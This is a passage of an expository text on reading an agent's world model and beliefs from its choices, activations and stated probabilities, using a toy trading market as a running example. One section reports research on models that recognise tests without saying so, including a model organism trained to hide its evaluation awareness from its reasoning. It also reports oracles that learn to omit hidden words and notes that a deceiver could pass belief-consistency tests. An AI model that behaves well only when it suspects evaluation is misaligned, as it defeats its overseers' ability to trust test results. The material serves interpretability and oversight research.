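Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the original restrictions: the agent may now choose at random and may see only part of the state. If it chooses at random, the examiner looks at which button it is more likely to press. The proof requires δ below one half, because an agent that always picks between the buttons by coin toss achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing about its world model.

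With N attempts, the new bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P)L / N] + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln[2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)]

With 25 attempts and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error for a probability of 0.5 is about 0.19, compared with 0.105 under the original theorem. For a probability of 0.01, the largest possible error is 0.087, almost nine times the probability.

The same bound holds even for an agent that sees nothing. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals have no deadline, so the agent can act at random until it has made enough attempts. It only needs to know which bet is more likely to succeed. The result might therefore be false for goals with a deadline. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it may not need to know the hidden probabilities. In a market, where nobody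 may know the agency's true finances, goals about observable prices are more realistic.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The examiner can ask whether the agent would rather bet on a break in a single attempt or on s quiet attempts in a row. If the chance of a break is 1%, a perfect agent switches to betting on the break when s reaches 459. If the chance is 2%, it switches at 194. An agent that assumes breaks are impossible never switches. These questions can distinguish small probabilities, but only if the agent can handle goals hundreds of steps long. The rules of the environment still have to stay fixed.

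Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks only that the agent do well on average over a set of bets about future observations. Simple yes-or-no bets reveal little, because an agent will bet on a recovery whether its chance is 51% or 99%. The remedy is to offer a lottery with known odds as the alternative. If the agent prefers the dip to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% one, it is treating the chance of recovery as somewhere between the two. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average shortfall of δ̄ from the best possible success rate,

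average squared error ≤ 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries and an average shortfall of 1%, the limit is 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.15.

One of Nayebi's results applies directly to regimes. Suppose the price is $94, and dips recover 80% of the time while the agency is buying but 20% of the time after it leaves. An agent that always bets on recovery does as well as possible in the first regime. In the second, it wins 20% of its bets when it could win 80%, a relative shortfall of 75%. If the tests are split evenly between the regimes, its average shortfall is 37.5%. An agent that does well on such tests must therefore have some memory of which regime it is in.

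But if only one test in a hundred comes from the period after the agency leaves, ignoring the change lowers the average score by just 0.75%, so an agent can score extremely well without tracking the regime. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

### Robust agents and causal models

An examiner can also keep the goal fixed and change the environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, conclude that an agent needs a causal model to keep making good decisions after such changes. A causal model describes what causes what, so it predicts the effects of outside interference, which a record of correlations does not. For example, a record may show that recoveries and the agency's purchases go together without showing what happens if the agency stops buying.

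*Robust agents learn causal world models* proves that, in almost all decision problems of the kind it studies, an agent that chooses well under a wide enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of everything that affects its payoff. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition. To control a result despite disturbances, the agent must know how the direct causes of that result work, then what affects those causes, and so on.

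The proof uses mixtures of changes. Suppose buying in a dip earns $5 if the price recovers and loses $5 if it doesn't. The examiner wants to know what chance of recovery, r, the agent assumes if the agency stops buying. Told that the agency has stopped, the agent declines to buy. Told that a recovery is certain, it buys. The examiner then describes a mixture in which the agency stops with probability q, and otherwise a recovery is certain. The expected profit from buying is

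q × (10r − 5) + (1 − q) × 5 = 5 − 10q(1 − r)

This is zero when q = 1/[2(1 − r)]. If the agent stops buying once q passes 0.625, then r is 0.2.

The examiner repeats the exercise for the case where the agency keeps buying, this time mixing in a guaranteed failure. If the answer is 0.9 only in this case, the agent acts as if the agency's purchases cause the recoveries. If the answer is 0.9 in both cases, the agent acts as if the agency makes no difference, and it will go on buying dips after the agency leaves.

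If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the recovered model contains errors that grow roughly in proportion to the agent's losses, and it may omit weak causal links. The original theorem also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as those of a trader too small to move prices. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions do affect their environment, such as a program that sells 75,000 futures contracts.

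An agent needs more knowledge to handle new environments than to handle new goals. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue every goal perfectly in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous conditions causes the other. It needs that knowledge only when something interferes with one of the conditions.

### What follows for an agent that is not robust

An agent without a good causal model must do badly under some of the changes the theorem covers. The theorem does not identify which ones, and the agent may never encounter them. A good trading record from a single regime is therefore poor evidence of a causal model.

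More training data may not help either. If every recovery in the data followed a purchase by the agency, the purchases may have caused the recoveries, or the agency may have been good at picking dips that would have recovered anyway. Both explanations fit the same prices but lead to opposite decisions once the agency leaves. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of adapting to new conditions. To solve it, the agent needs data from a changed environment or an extra assumption about how the data arose.

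Losing money after a break does not prove that an agent has the wrong causal model, because the agent may have planned badly or not noticed the break. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows what has changed, which makes its task easier than a real trader's. They expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model, but they do not prove how much.

The theorem covers changes to variables already in the model, but not the arrival of a new variable, such as a previously unknown agency that begins to buy.

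### Practical limits

The experiment's small environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. With 25 attempts per goal, an examiner who halves the range of k with each question needs about five questions per transition, or about 10,000 in all. A market described by ten variables with ten values each has 10 billion states and more than 10²⁰ possible transitions, which is far too many to check.

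The examiner can instead ask about one transition. Five questions might be enough to learn what chance of recovery an agent assumes there would be without the agency. But this helps only an examiner who already suspects that the agency matters.

This method cannot be used on many automated agents because they don't accept new goals. The margin formula at Interactive Brokers, Knight Capital's order router and the toy program each follow one fixed rule. Their code is readable, so algebra and model checking suit them better. A language-model agent accepts new goals in words, but it may not pursue an unusual chain of 51 steps as competently as the theorem requires.

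That competence is hard to measure because calculating δ requires knowing how well the best possible agent would do, which depends on the same probabilities the examiner is trying to recover. Richens and colleagues could calculate δ because they had built the environment. For a real market, an examiner would have to estimate δ from results produced under past regimes.

### Is the recovered model a belief?

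Richens and colleagues claim only that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses this model to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense. They contrast their result with a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which assigns beliefs to anyone whose preferences are consistent enough. These beliefs need not match the world, and one could even assign some to an agent that acts at random.

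Their own theorem has the opposite drawback for finding mistakes. It assumes that the agent does well in the real environment, so the recovered model has to be close to the truth. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that is wrong because a hidden assumption has failed.

They offer a second version that fits this case better. It assumes the agent pursues its goals nearly as well as its own model of the world allows. Asking the same questions then recovers the agent's model, whether it is right or wrong. If the agent bets as if 90% of dips recover, but recent data suggest that only 20% do, the difference exposes the agent's assumption.

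This version assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it consistently, which an examiner can partly test. As k rises, "at most k" becomes steadily more likely, so a consistent agent should switch buttons only once, though it may waver where the two bets are nearly equal. An agent that keeps switching elsewhere is not acting on any single probability.

It may not matter to a risk manager whether the 90% is a real belief, since an agent that acts on it will lose the same money either way. It matters more for predicting what the agent will do outside the test, because a language model might bet sensibly on a hypothetical market and still follow a crude habit when it trades. An agent may also have learned that the agency supports the price but plan too poorly for this to affect its choices. In that case, examining its internal activations might be the only way to find out what it has learned.

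## Reading a world model inside a network

Someone who inspects a model's activations may find that they contradict what its choices suggest. The clearest example is a dispute over a network that learned to give taxi directions in Manhattan.

### The taxi models of 2024

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether a network that predicts sequences well must have learned the structure of the world behind them. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and wrote each ride as a line of text with an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "northeast". They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next turn without ever showing them a map.

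One model learned from shortest routes, another from "noisy" shortest routes, and a third from random walks through the city. For the noisy routes, the researchers randomly altered the street lengths, much as traffic changes travel times.

All three models did well on the usual tests. At least 99% of their predicted turns were legal, and the shortest-route model found the true shortest path on 97% of new trips. But legal turns can be weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns. Each column holds 1,000 disks, and players may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

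They therefore tried to draw the map that the random-walk model's directions implied. Their algorithm matched each turn to a real street where it could and otherwise added a new one. The resulting map included streets labeled northwest that ran east, and flyovers that crossed other streets. Random errors did not seem to explain this, because a map drawn from correct directions with errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real Manhattan.

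They also forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with another legal turn and let the model continue from there. The table shows the share of rides that were still valid.

| Training routes | Replacement turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | Random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
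| Random walks | Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Shortest | Model's least likely | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | Model's least likely | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Model's least likely | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns. At a detour rate of 1%, about 32% of such rides would include at least one replaced turn, and the success rate fell by 30 points. Almost every ride with a single detour therefore seems to have failed. The shortest-route model depended on the hidden assumption that the taxi always takes the turn the model predicts.

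Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the three models had come close to recovering the street map.

### An accurate map inside the same model

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internals in *World Modeling in Transformers* and found an accurate map. At every step of a ride, each of the model's 48 layers produces a list of 1,600 numbers, called an activation. The researchers wanted to know whether these numbers contained the taxi's position.

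One way to find out is a linear probe. The researchers collect activations from rides where they know the position, and fit a weighted sum of the 1,600 numbers for each intersection, so that the right intersection gets the highest total. They then test the weights on new rides. A simpler method uses differences of means. For each intersection v, the researchers average the activations from every visit, which gives c_v, and subtract the average over all intersections, c̄:

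u_v = c_v − c̄

The result, u_v, is the direction in which the activation shifts when the taxi is at v. The average closest to a new activation gives the predicted position. At layer 18, this method identified the position 99.7% of the time, compared with 98.1% for the probe. For 99.6% of the intersections, it was right on at least nine visits out of ten.

This alone would not settle the dispute. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues had already fitted a probe that found this model's position 99% of the time. A network can contain information that it never uses, so Beckmann and colleagues edited the activations to see whether the model's behavior changed. In their "teleportation" test, the taxi is at intersection X, one turn from its goal. Another intersection, T, is also one turn from the goal, but in a different direction. The researchers change the activation h to

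h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

If the model uses this signal to navigate, it should now choose the turn that leads from T to the goal. It did so in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the researchers used random intersections. Edits based on the probe's weights worked at most 59% of the time. The probe read the position nearly as well as the averages did, but its weights were a poorer match for what the model used.

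The researchers also tested whether the model represents the streets connecting intersections. They fitted a separate probe for each of the eight possible turns to predict which intersection that turn would lead to. These probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections they had not seen in training. In another test, the researchers inserted the signal for an intersection, gave the model a turn, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. It was the correct one for 76.6% of 8,934 streets. This lower figure may understate how well the model represents the streets, because in a smaller model, scores on this test fell later in training while probe scores kept improving.

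### How a good map can produce impossible streets

The signals for 4,516 intersections share a small part of the activation, so they overlap. Normally the signal for the taxi's true position is by far the strongest. Beckmann and colleagues found that it weakens sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and still has at least 20 to go. The signal for a wrong intersection can then be stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. An algorithm that draws a map from such turns has to add a street that exists neither in the city nor in the model's internal map.

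These states were rare in training because most training rides began close to their destination. They made up 0.1% of the steps in training-style rides. In rides like those used to reconstruct the map, they made up 5.4% of the steps but accounted for 57.4% of the illegal turns. Many smaller confusions were harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar signals.

Forced detours caused the same trouble. A single detour hardly affected the position signal, but repeated ones left the taxi far from its goal late in the ride. To test the diagnosis, the researchers added the signal for the true position after every turn. On ordinary test rides, this raised the share that stayed on real streets from 91.5% to 97.3%, removing about two-thirds of the failures. With 75% forced detours, it raised success only from 63.1% to 71.9%, removing about a quarter. The diagnosis therefore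 explains the impossible streets better than it explains the failed detours. Adding the signal is also not a practical repair, since the researchers had to supply the true position themselves.

### A wrong map or a right map wrongly used

The reply centers on the random-walk model. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on the other two and got very different results:

| Training routes | Intersections read reliably | Next intersection predicted by probe | Success with 75% forced detours |
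|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The 2024 conclusion largely holds for the models trained on shortest routes. A probe could still read the shortest-route model's position 92% of the time, but edits based on that probe produced the right turn in only 20.5% of scenes. The detour test had ranked the three models correctly, but it could not show that the random-walk model was failing for a different reason.

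A model without a map needs a different repair from one that has a good map but loses track of its position. The first needs data that cover the streets more fully, as random walks do, or a different training method. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, took the 2024 result as evidence of a missing map. They trained models to predict several turns ahead, with a penalty if those predictions did not match the model's own later activations. They report more legal routes and better recovery from disturbances. A model that loses track of its position needs training on the situations where that happens, such as long rides that are still far from the goal.

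The same goes for an agent in the toy market that keeps buying dips after the stockpile agency has left. If it never learned that the agency's purchases held prices up, it needs data from another regime. If it has only failed to notice that the agency is gone, it needs a better signal, such as the agency's remaining cash.

Manhattan's streets, however, did not change during these experiments. If the city closed a street, an internal map that had been perfect would become wrong, but a probe fitted to the old streets would still show it as accurate. The researchers also knew the taxi's true position at every step, so they could label the data for their probes. To probe a trading agent for "the agency is buying", an examiner would likewise need to label each day by whether the agency was buying.

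### Activation Oracles

Some newer methods turn activations into words, so the examiner doesn't need a separate probe for each idea. An Activation Oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) describes the oracle as a copy of the model under examination with a small set of extra trainable weights. It is trained on about a million examples, each pairing saved activations with a known answer. The questions cover hidden instructions, yes-or-no facts and the words near the point where the activation was recorded.

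To pass an activation h to the oracle, the software adds it to the oracle's own activation r at a placeholder in the question, after scaling it to the same length:

r + ‖r‖ × h/‖h‖

Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracles received only activations, so they could not copy the word from text. Random guessing among the 20 possible words would succeed 5% of the time.

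The last two columns of the table show how well two measures of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model examined | Correct in free text | Correct when choosing from 20 words | Confidence the oracle states | Agreement among 20 repeated answers |
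|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The stated confidence is useless, since the Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer appears is a much better measure of confidence. Offering a list of words works best, and the more confident half of those answers was right at least 90% of the time. But someone looking for an unknown assumption has no such list and must rely on free-text answers, which all four oracles got wrong more often than right.

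Oracles can also learn not to report something. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on the activations of models that were hiding a word. The oracles became worse at naming that word, although the researchers had expected them to specialize in it. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the ordinary model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and the oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse.

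A probe could still find the word inside the oracle, and switching off the oracle's extra weights in some middle layers partly restored the answer. When models hid their word more strictly, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

This result is worrying because hidden assumptions often concern conditions that never changed during training. An oracle that learns to ignore whatever is always present may leave out those conditions. This concern is speculative, since Bersia and Gaintseva tested only five words on one base model.

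### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle still needs a question. A natural language autoencoder writes a description of an activation without being asked anything specific. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under examination. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text z. The reconstructor sees only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Its result is ĥ(z), and the verbalizer's reward is

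−‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The reward increases as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so both copies first learn from Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. At that stage, the reconstruction typically accounts for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations. Further training raises this to between 60% and 80%.

The method has found an assumption that nobody had thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

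The descriptions also contain false statements. For a text about a royal dynasty, for example, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) explains that training favors any description that helps the reconstructor reduce its error, whether or not it is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and put more trust in claims that recur across several neighboring words.

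Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how much a reader can learn from the descriptions these autoencoders give of a model's activations. Language-model judges had to pick the true account of a conversation from close but false rivals. A score of 0% means that the evidence helped no more than a description of some other conversation would, and 100% means a perfect ranking. Judges scored 12% for one model and about 25% for another when they read the descriptions, and between 92% and 100% when they read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from.

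Denamganaï also tested a harder case, whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A reader can't tell this from the text alone, so he determined whether it had by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe found this information in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran a similar test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. The scores stopped improving early in training, and they suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. Denamganaï's probe results suggest that the information is there and the verbalizer leaves it out, although the two studies used different models and tasks. This matters for regime breaks because whether an agent would still buy if the agency left is also a question about what a model would do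 under different conditions.

Bazzani and Mossing also report more encouraging results. They asked a small model to judge a blogger's age group, the period of an old book and an essay writer's native language. The model was usually more accurate when reading descriptions of its own activations than when reading the text, so the descriptions exposed knowledge that it could not report directly. But a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better from the text alone.

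Every test score rose during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the reconstructions kept improving but some scores fell, including those for the period of a book and for the steps behind a mathematical answer. Rewarding true claims during a short final phase reduced the number of false ones, but when the researchers rewarded true claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

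### Unspoken beliefs about being tested

An agent can be wrong about whether it is being tested. If it behaves well only when it suspects a test, its test results will not carry over to real use. Developers usually look for such suspicions in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so they miss any that it doesn't write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after a conversation whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

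Descriptions of activations can help fill this gap. Bazzani and Mossing report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, these descriptions revealed cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of suspicion in Opus 4.6 more often in tests than in real conversations, and less often once they made the test prompts more realistic.

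These are sensible checks, but nobody can observe what the model believed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts them as evidence that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. That state might be a belief about being tested or only a response to prompts that look artificial.

To have a case where they knew the answer in advance, Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism, which is a model trained to have a property researchers want to study. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep using the symbol but to stop discussing evaluation in its reasoning. When the researchers told the model that it belonged to this family, it used the symbol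 on 99.7% of the questions in a standard knowledge exam and in 14.8% of ordinary chats. When they also told it that it was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% everywhere.

They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. They tested linear probes, an Activation Oracle and the Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes more likely later on. All three tools came from the original model, so none contained information about the symbol. The scores use the same scale as the oracles' confidence scores, where 0.5 is chance.

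| Prompts | Best probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (ordinary chats) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Even these scores are probably too high, because they are the best results from ten probes, 22 ways of reading the lens and 18 ways of reading the oracle's answers. The BBH scores also mean little, because the first word of each prompt is almost enough to identify the answer.

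The symbol is an imperfect label. It appeared on nearly every exam question but on only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test that the original model had more often identified as a test of its intentions. The organism therefore mostly marks questions that look like exams. Such questions should be easy to recognize, which makes the poor scores more discouraging. But the scores do not measure how well the tools would detect a model's suspicion that a realistic scenario is staged. Donnelly and colleagues also did not test natural language autoencoders.

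## Comparing what an agent says it believes with what it does

Probes and Activation Oracles need a model's activations, which outsiders usually can't get for commercial models. A reviewer without that access can still ask a trading agent, "What is the chance that this dip will recover?" and get an answer within moments, needing neither labeled data nor thousands of bets.

The probability an agent states may have nothing to do with how it trades. A language model might write "80%" because its training text contains many such estimates, then decide whether to buy for other reasons. Further training can also distort the probabilities it states. Checking whether the figure is accurate doesn't settle the question, because an agent can report its real belief and be wrong, or state a correct figure that it never uses. A reviewer looking for hidden assumptions needs to know which beliefs the agent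 acts on, and so has to compare its answers with its actions.

### When an action reveals more than an answer

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, propose two tests that compare a model's stated beliefs with its actions. The researchers describe a case to the model and ask for the probability p that some condition θ is true. In a separate conversation, they describe the same case and ask the model to act. This keeps the first answer from influencing the second, as it is known to do in experiments on people. They then compare p, the action a and the truth about θ, which the model never sees.

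In the first test, they check whether the action still helps to predict the truth once an observer knows the stated probability. If the stated probability contains everything the agent knows about θ, the action should add nothing:

a ⊥ θ | p

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar (|) means "given". Suppose two agents each see 200 dips in the toy market and state a 70% chance of recovery for each one.

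| Agent | Decision | Dips | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Buy | 100 | 90 |
| First | Don't buy | 100 | 50 |
| Second | Buy | 100 | 70 |
| Second | Don't buy | 100 | 70 |

Both agents' answers are accurate on average, since 140 of the 200 dips recovered in each case. But the first agent is good at picking dips that recover, so it must be using information in its decisions that it leaves out of its answers. Perhaps it buys mostly while the stockpile agency is active. An observer who knows only the stated 70% predicts recoveries with an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. An observer who also knows whether the first agent bought can predict 90% when it did and 50% when it didn't, which lowers the error by 19%, to 0.17.

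The second agent passes, but only because its purchases have no connection with anything. The second test catches such agents by checking whether actions shift as the stated probability rises. For any two stated probabilities p < p′, it requires

Σ qₐ(p) dₐ ≤ Σ qₐ(p′) dₐ

where qₐ(p) is how often the agent chooses action a when it states p, and dₐ is how much more that action is worth to the agent if θ is true than if it is false. The two sides may be equal only if the agent chooses its actions equally often at both probabilities. With just two actions, buying and not buying, the share of purchases has to rise steadily. An agent that buys 30% of the time when it states 60%, 60% of the time when it states 70%, and 20% of the time when it states 80% fails.

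The examiner doesn't need to know what the agent wants, because software searches for any values of dₐ that fit. The agent also doesn't have to be perfectly rational. Yamin and colleagues allow any agent that chooses its action probabilities q to maximize

Σ qₐ × (expected value of action a) − C(q)

The penalty C(q) allows some randomness in the agent's choices. One version describes an agent that usually but not always picks the better action. Another describes an agent penalized for departing from a default policy, which is similar to how developers often train language models.

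The tests assume that the agent's preferences depend only on its action and the outcome, not on other details of the case. If an agent buys only on Mondays out of habit, and dips on Mondays happen to recover more often, the first test counts the habit as an unstated belief, and an outside observer could not distinguish the two.

Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent passes both tests, some nearly rational agent that held the stated beliefs would behave the same way. This result does not prove that the tested agent holds those beliefs, and a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass both tests.

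### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested a language model on four medical diagnosis tasks. Two used patient data with real outcomes, on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used probability models that a pediatric expert had built for babies and children with a fever or unexplained crying. For each task, they described 200 patients to the language model, five times each. It could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

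The table shows how much the prediction error fell when the researchers added the model's action to its stated probability. Zero means the action did not improve the predictions, and negative figures mean it made them slightly worse.

| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4% | 9.9% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Crying | 6.3% | 6.9% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
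| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% |
| Average | 6.2% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 15.2% |

A more sensitive statistical test found some unstated information in all 16 combinations. Correcting the stated probabilities for over- or underconfidence did not remove it. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated beliefs are imperfect but that the gaps are small for the strongest models.

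That summary fits the averages but not the heart disease results, where DeepSeek-R1's gap was larger than Llama's and about the size of the first toy agent's. A model may report its beliefs accurately on diabetes but not on heart disease, so a developer would have to repeat the test for each new task.

Results were better on the second test. In nine of the 16 combinations, actions clearly changed with the stated probability. Six more showed no clear violation, and one, Llama on fever, failed.

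The researchers also checked whether the models' probabilities fit together. Suppose a trading agent puts the chance of recovery at 90% while the agency is buying and 20% after it leaves, and is 95% sure that the agency is still buying. Its overall figure should then be

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865

If the agent says 80%, its answers conflict. The language models were usually much less consistent in this way than a statistical baseline, and models that did well on the action tests were not always consistent. An examiner therefore can't use the overall figure to work out what an agent expects after a regime break, and needs to ask about that and test it separately.

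That answer is hard to test because the method needs cases with known outcomes, and records from before the break contain none for a market without the agency.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

A belief might also show up as a pattern across many imperfect answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, from a model's answers to many questions about the same case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief. (Wilder also worked on the study of medical tasks.)

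Each model receives 16 prompts about each case. Three call for an estimate of how likely something is, one as a number and two as a choice among five categories. The other 13 call for a yes-or-no decision. Some of these set a probability above which the model should act, specify how bad different mistakes would be, or offer a bet.

For a yes-or-no decision j, the equation is

logit P(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

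Here logit(z) is ln[z/(1 − z)], the logarithm of the odds. The number αⱼ sets how readily the model acts on prompt j, and βⱼ, which must be positive, sets how sharply its choices respond to the belief. The model acts half the time when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. For example, if βⱼ is 3 and αⱼ is 2.08, that happens at a belief of one third. It would act 11% of the time at a belief of 20% and 89% at a belief of 50%.

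When a prompt asks for a numerical probability, the answer varies randomly around z. This ties z to the scale of ordinary probabilities.

Smolin and Wilder ran nine language models on 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf (in which players try to identify a hidden enemy) and predicting the results of social science experiments. They estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the ones they had held back.

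For the most capable models, z correctly ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of held-back answers, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Both figures were much lower for the weaker models. Their choices still tended to change with z, but noisily, while the most capable models came close to following a rule of acting whenever z passed a fixed threshold. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

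When Smolin and Wilder applied the equation to a field or prompt style that they had not used to fit it, its predictions stayed accurate for the strong models but got significantly worse for the weak ones.

The most practical result for developers is that, in the best models, the answer to "How likely is it?" alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This supports asking that question, at least for strong models and simple decisions. Smolin and Wilder did not test long tasks in which an agent takes many actions.

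They found that a model's belief can change as it reasons. They had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. The probability a model gives in a fresh conversation may therefore differ from the one an agent is using after hours of work.

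### Bets that contradict stated beliefs

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Pal and colleagues, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It tested whether language models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder cite it as evidence that beliefs and actions can be inconsistent.

Part of the conflict comes from different standards of consistency. Suppose a model states a 60% chance that a price will recover, but declines a bet that wins $2 if it does and loses $1 if it doesn't. The bet's expected profit is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = $0.80, so declining seems to contradict the stated belief if the model is judged by expected profit. But the model may be consistently following a stricter rule, under which it declines every such bet unless its belief is at least 75%.

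| Belief | Choice with the higher expected profit | Choice of a model with a 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Decline | Decline |
| 40% | Accept | Decline |
| 60% | Accept | Decline |
| 80% | Accept | Accept |

Two of the four choices in the last column go against expected profit, but one belief and one threshold explain all four. Smolin and Wilder found this kind of pattern in weaker models, which often required a higher probability when the prompt described a decision as a bet. The strongest models mostly did not show this effect. A high threshold could also be reasonable for an agent that dislikes risk.

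The findings are therefore compatible if the inconsistent bets follow a stable pattern. If a model's bets instead vary at random with the wording, no single belief explains them, and the latent-belief equation will predict them badly. Either way, an agent that states a probability of 60% may not take every bet that is profitable at 60%. Its stated probabilities may rank cases correctly, but finding the threshold at which it acts requires observing its behavior.

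### Changing a belief and watching what happens

The studies so far compare answers and actions across many cases. A more direct method is to change one belief and see whether the behavior changes with it. Suppose the toy market's agent puts the chance of recovery at 80% and buys every dip. An examiner then tells it that the stockpile agency has stopped buying.

| Answer after the message | Purchases after the message | Likely explanation |
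|---|---|---|
| Falls to 20% | Stop | The purchases depended on the agency, or on something else the message changed |
| Falls to 20% | Continue | The purchases don't depend on the stated belief |
| Stays at 80% | Continue | The agent ignored the message or thinks the agency makes no difference |
| Stays at 80% | Stop | The purchases depend on something the answer leaves out |

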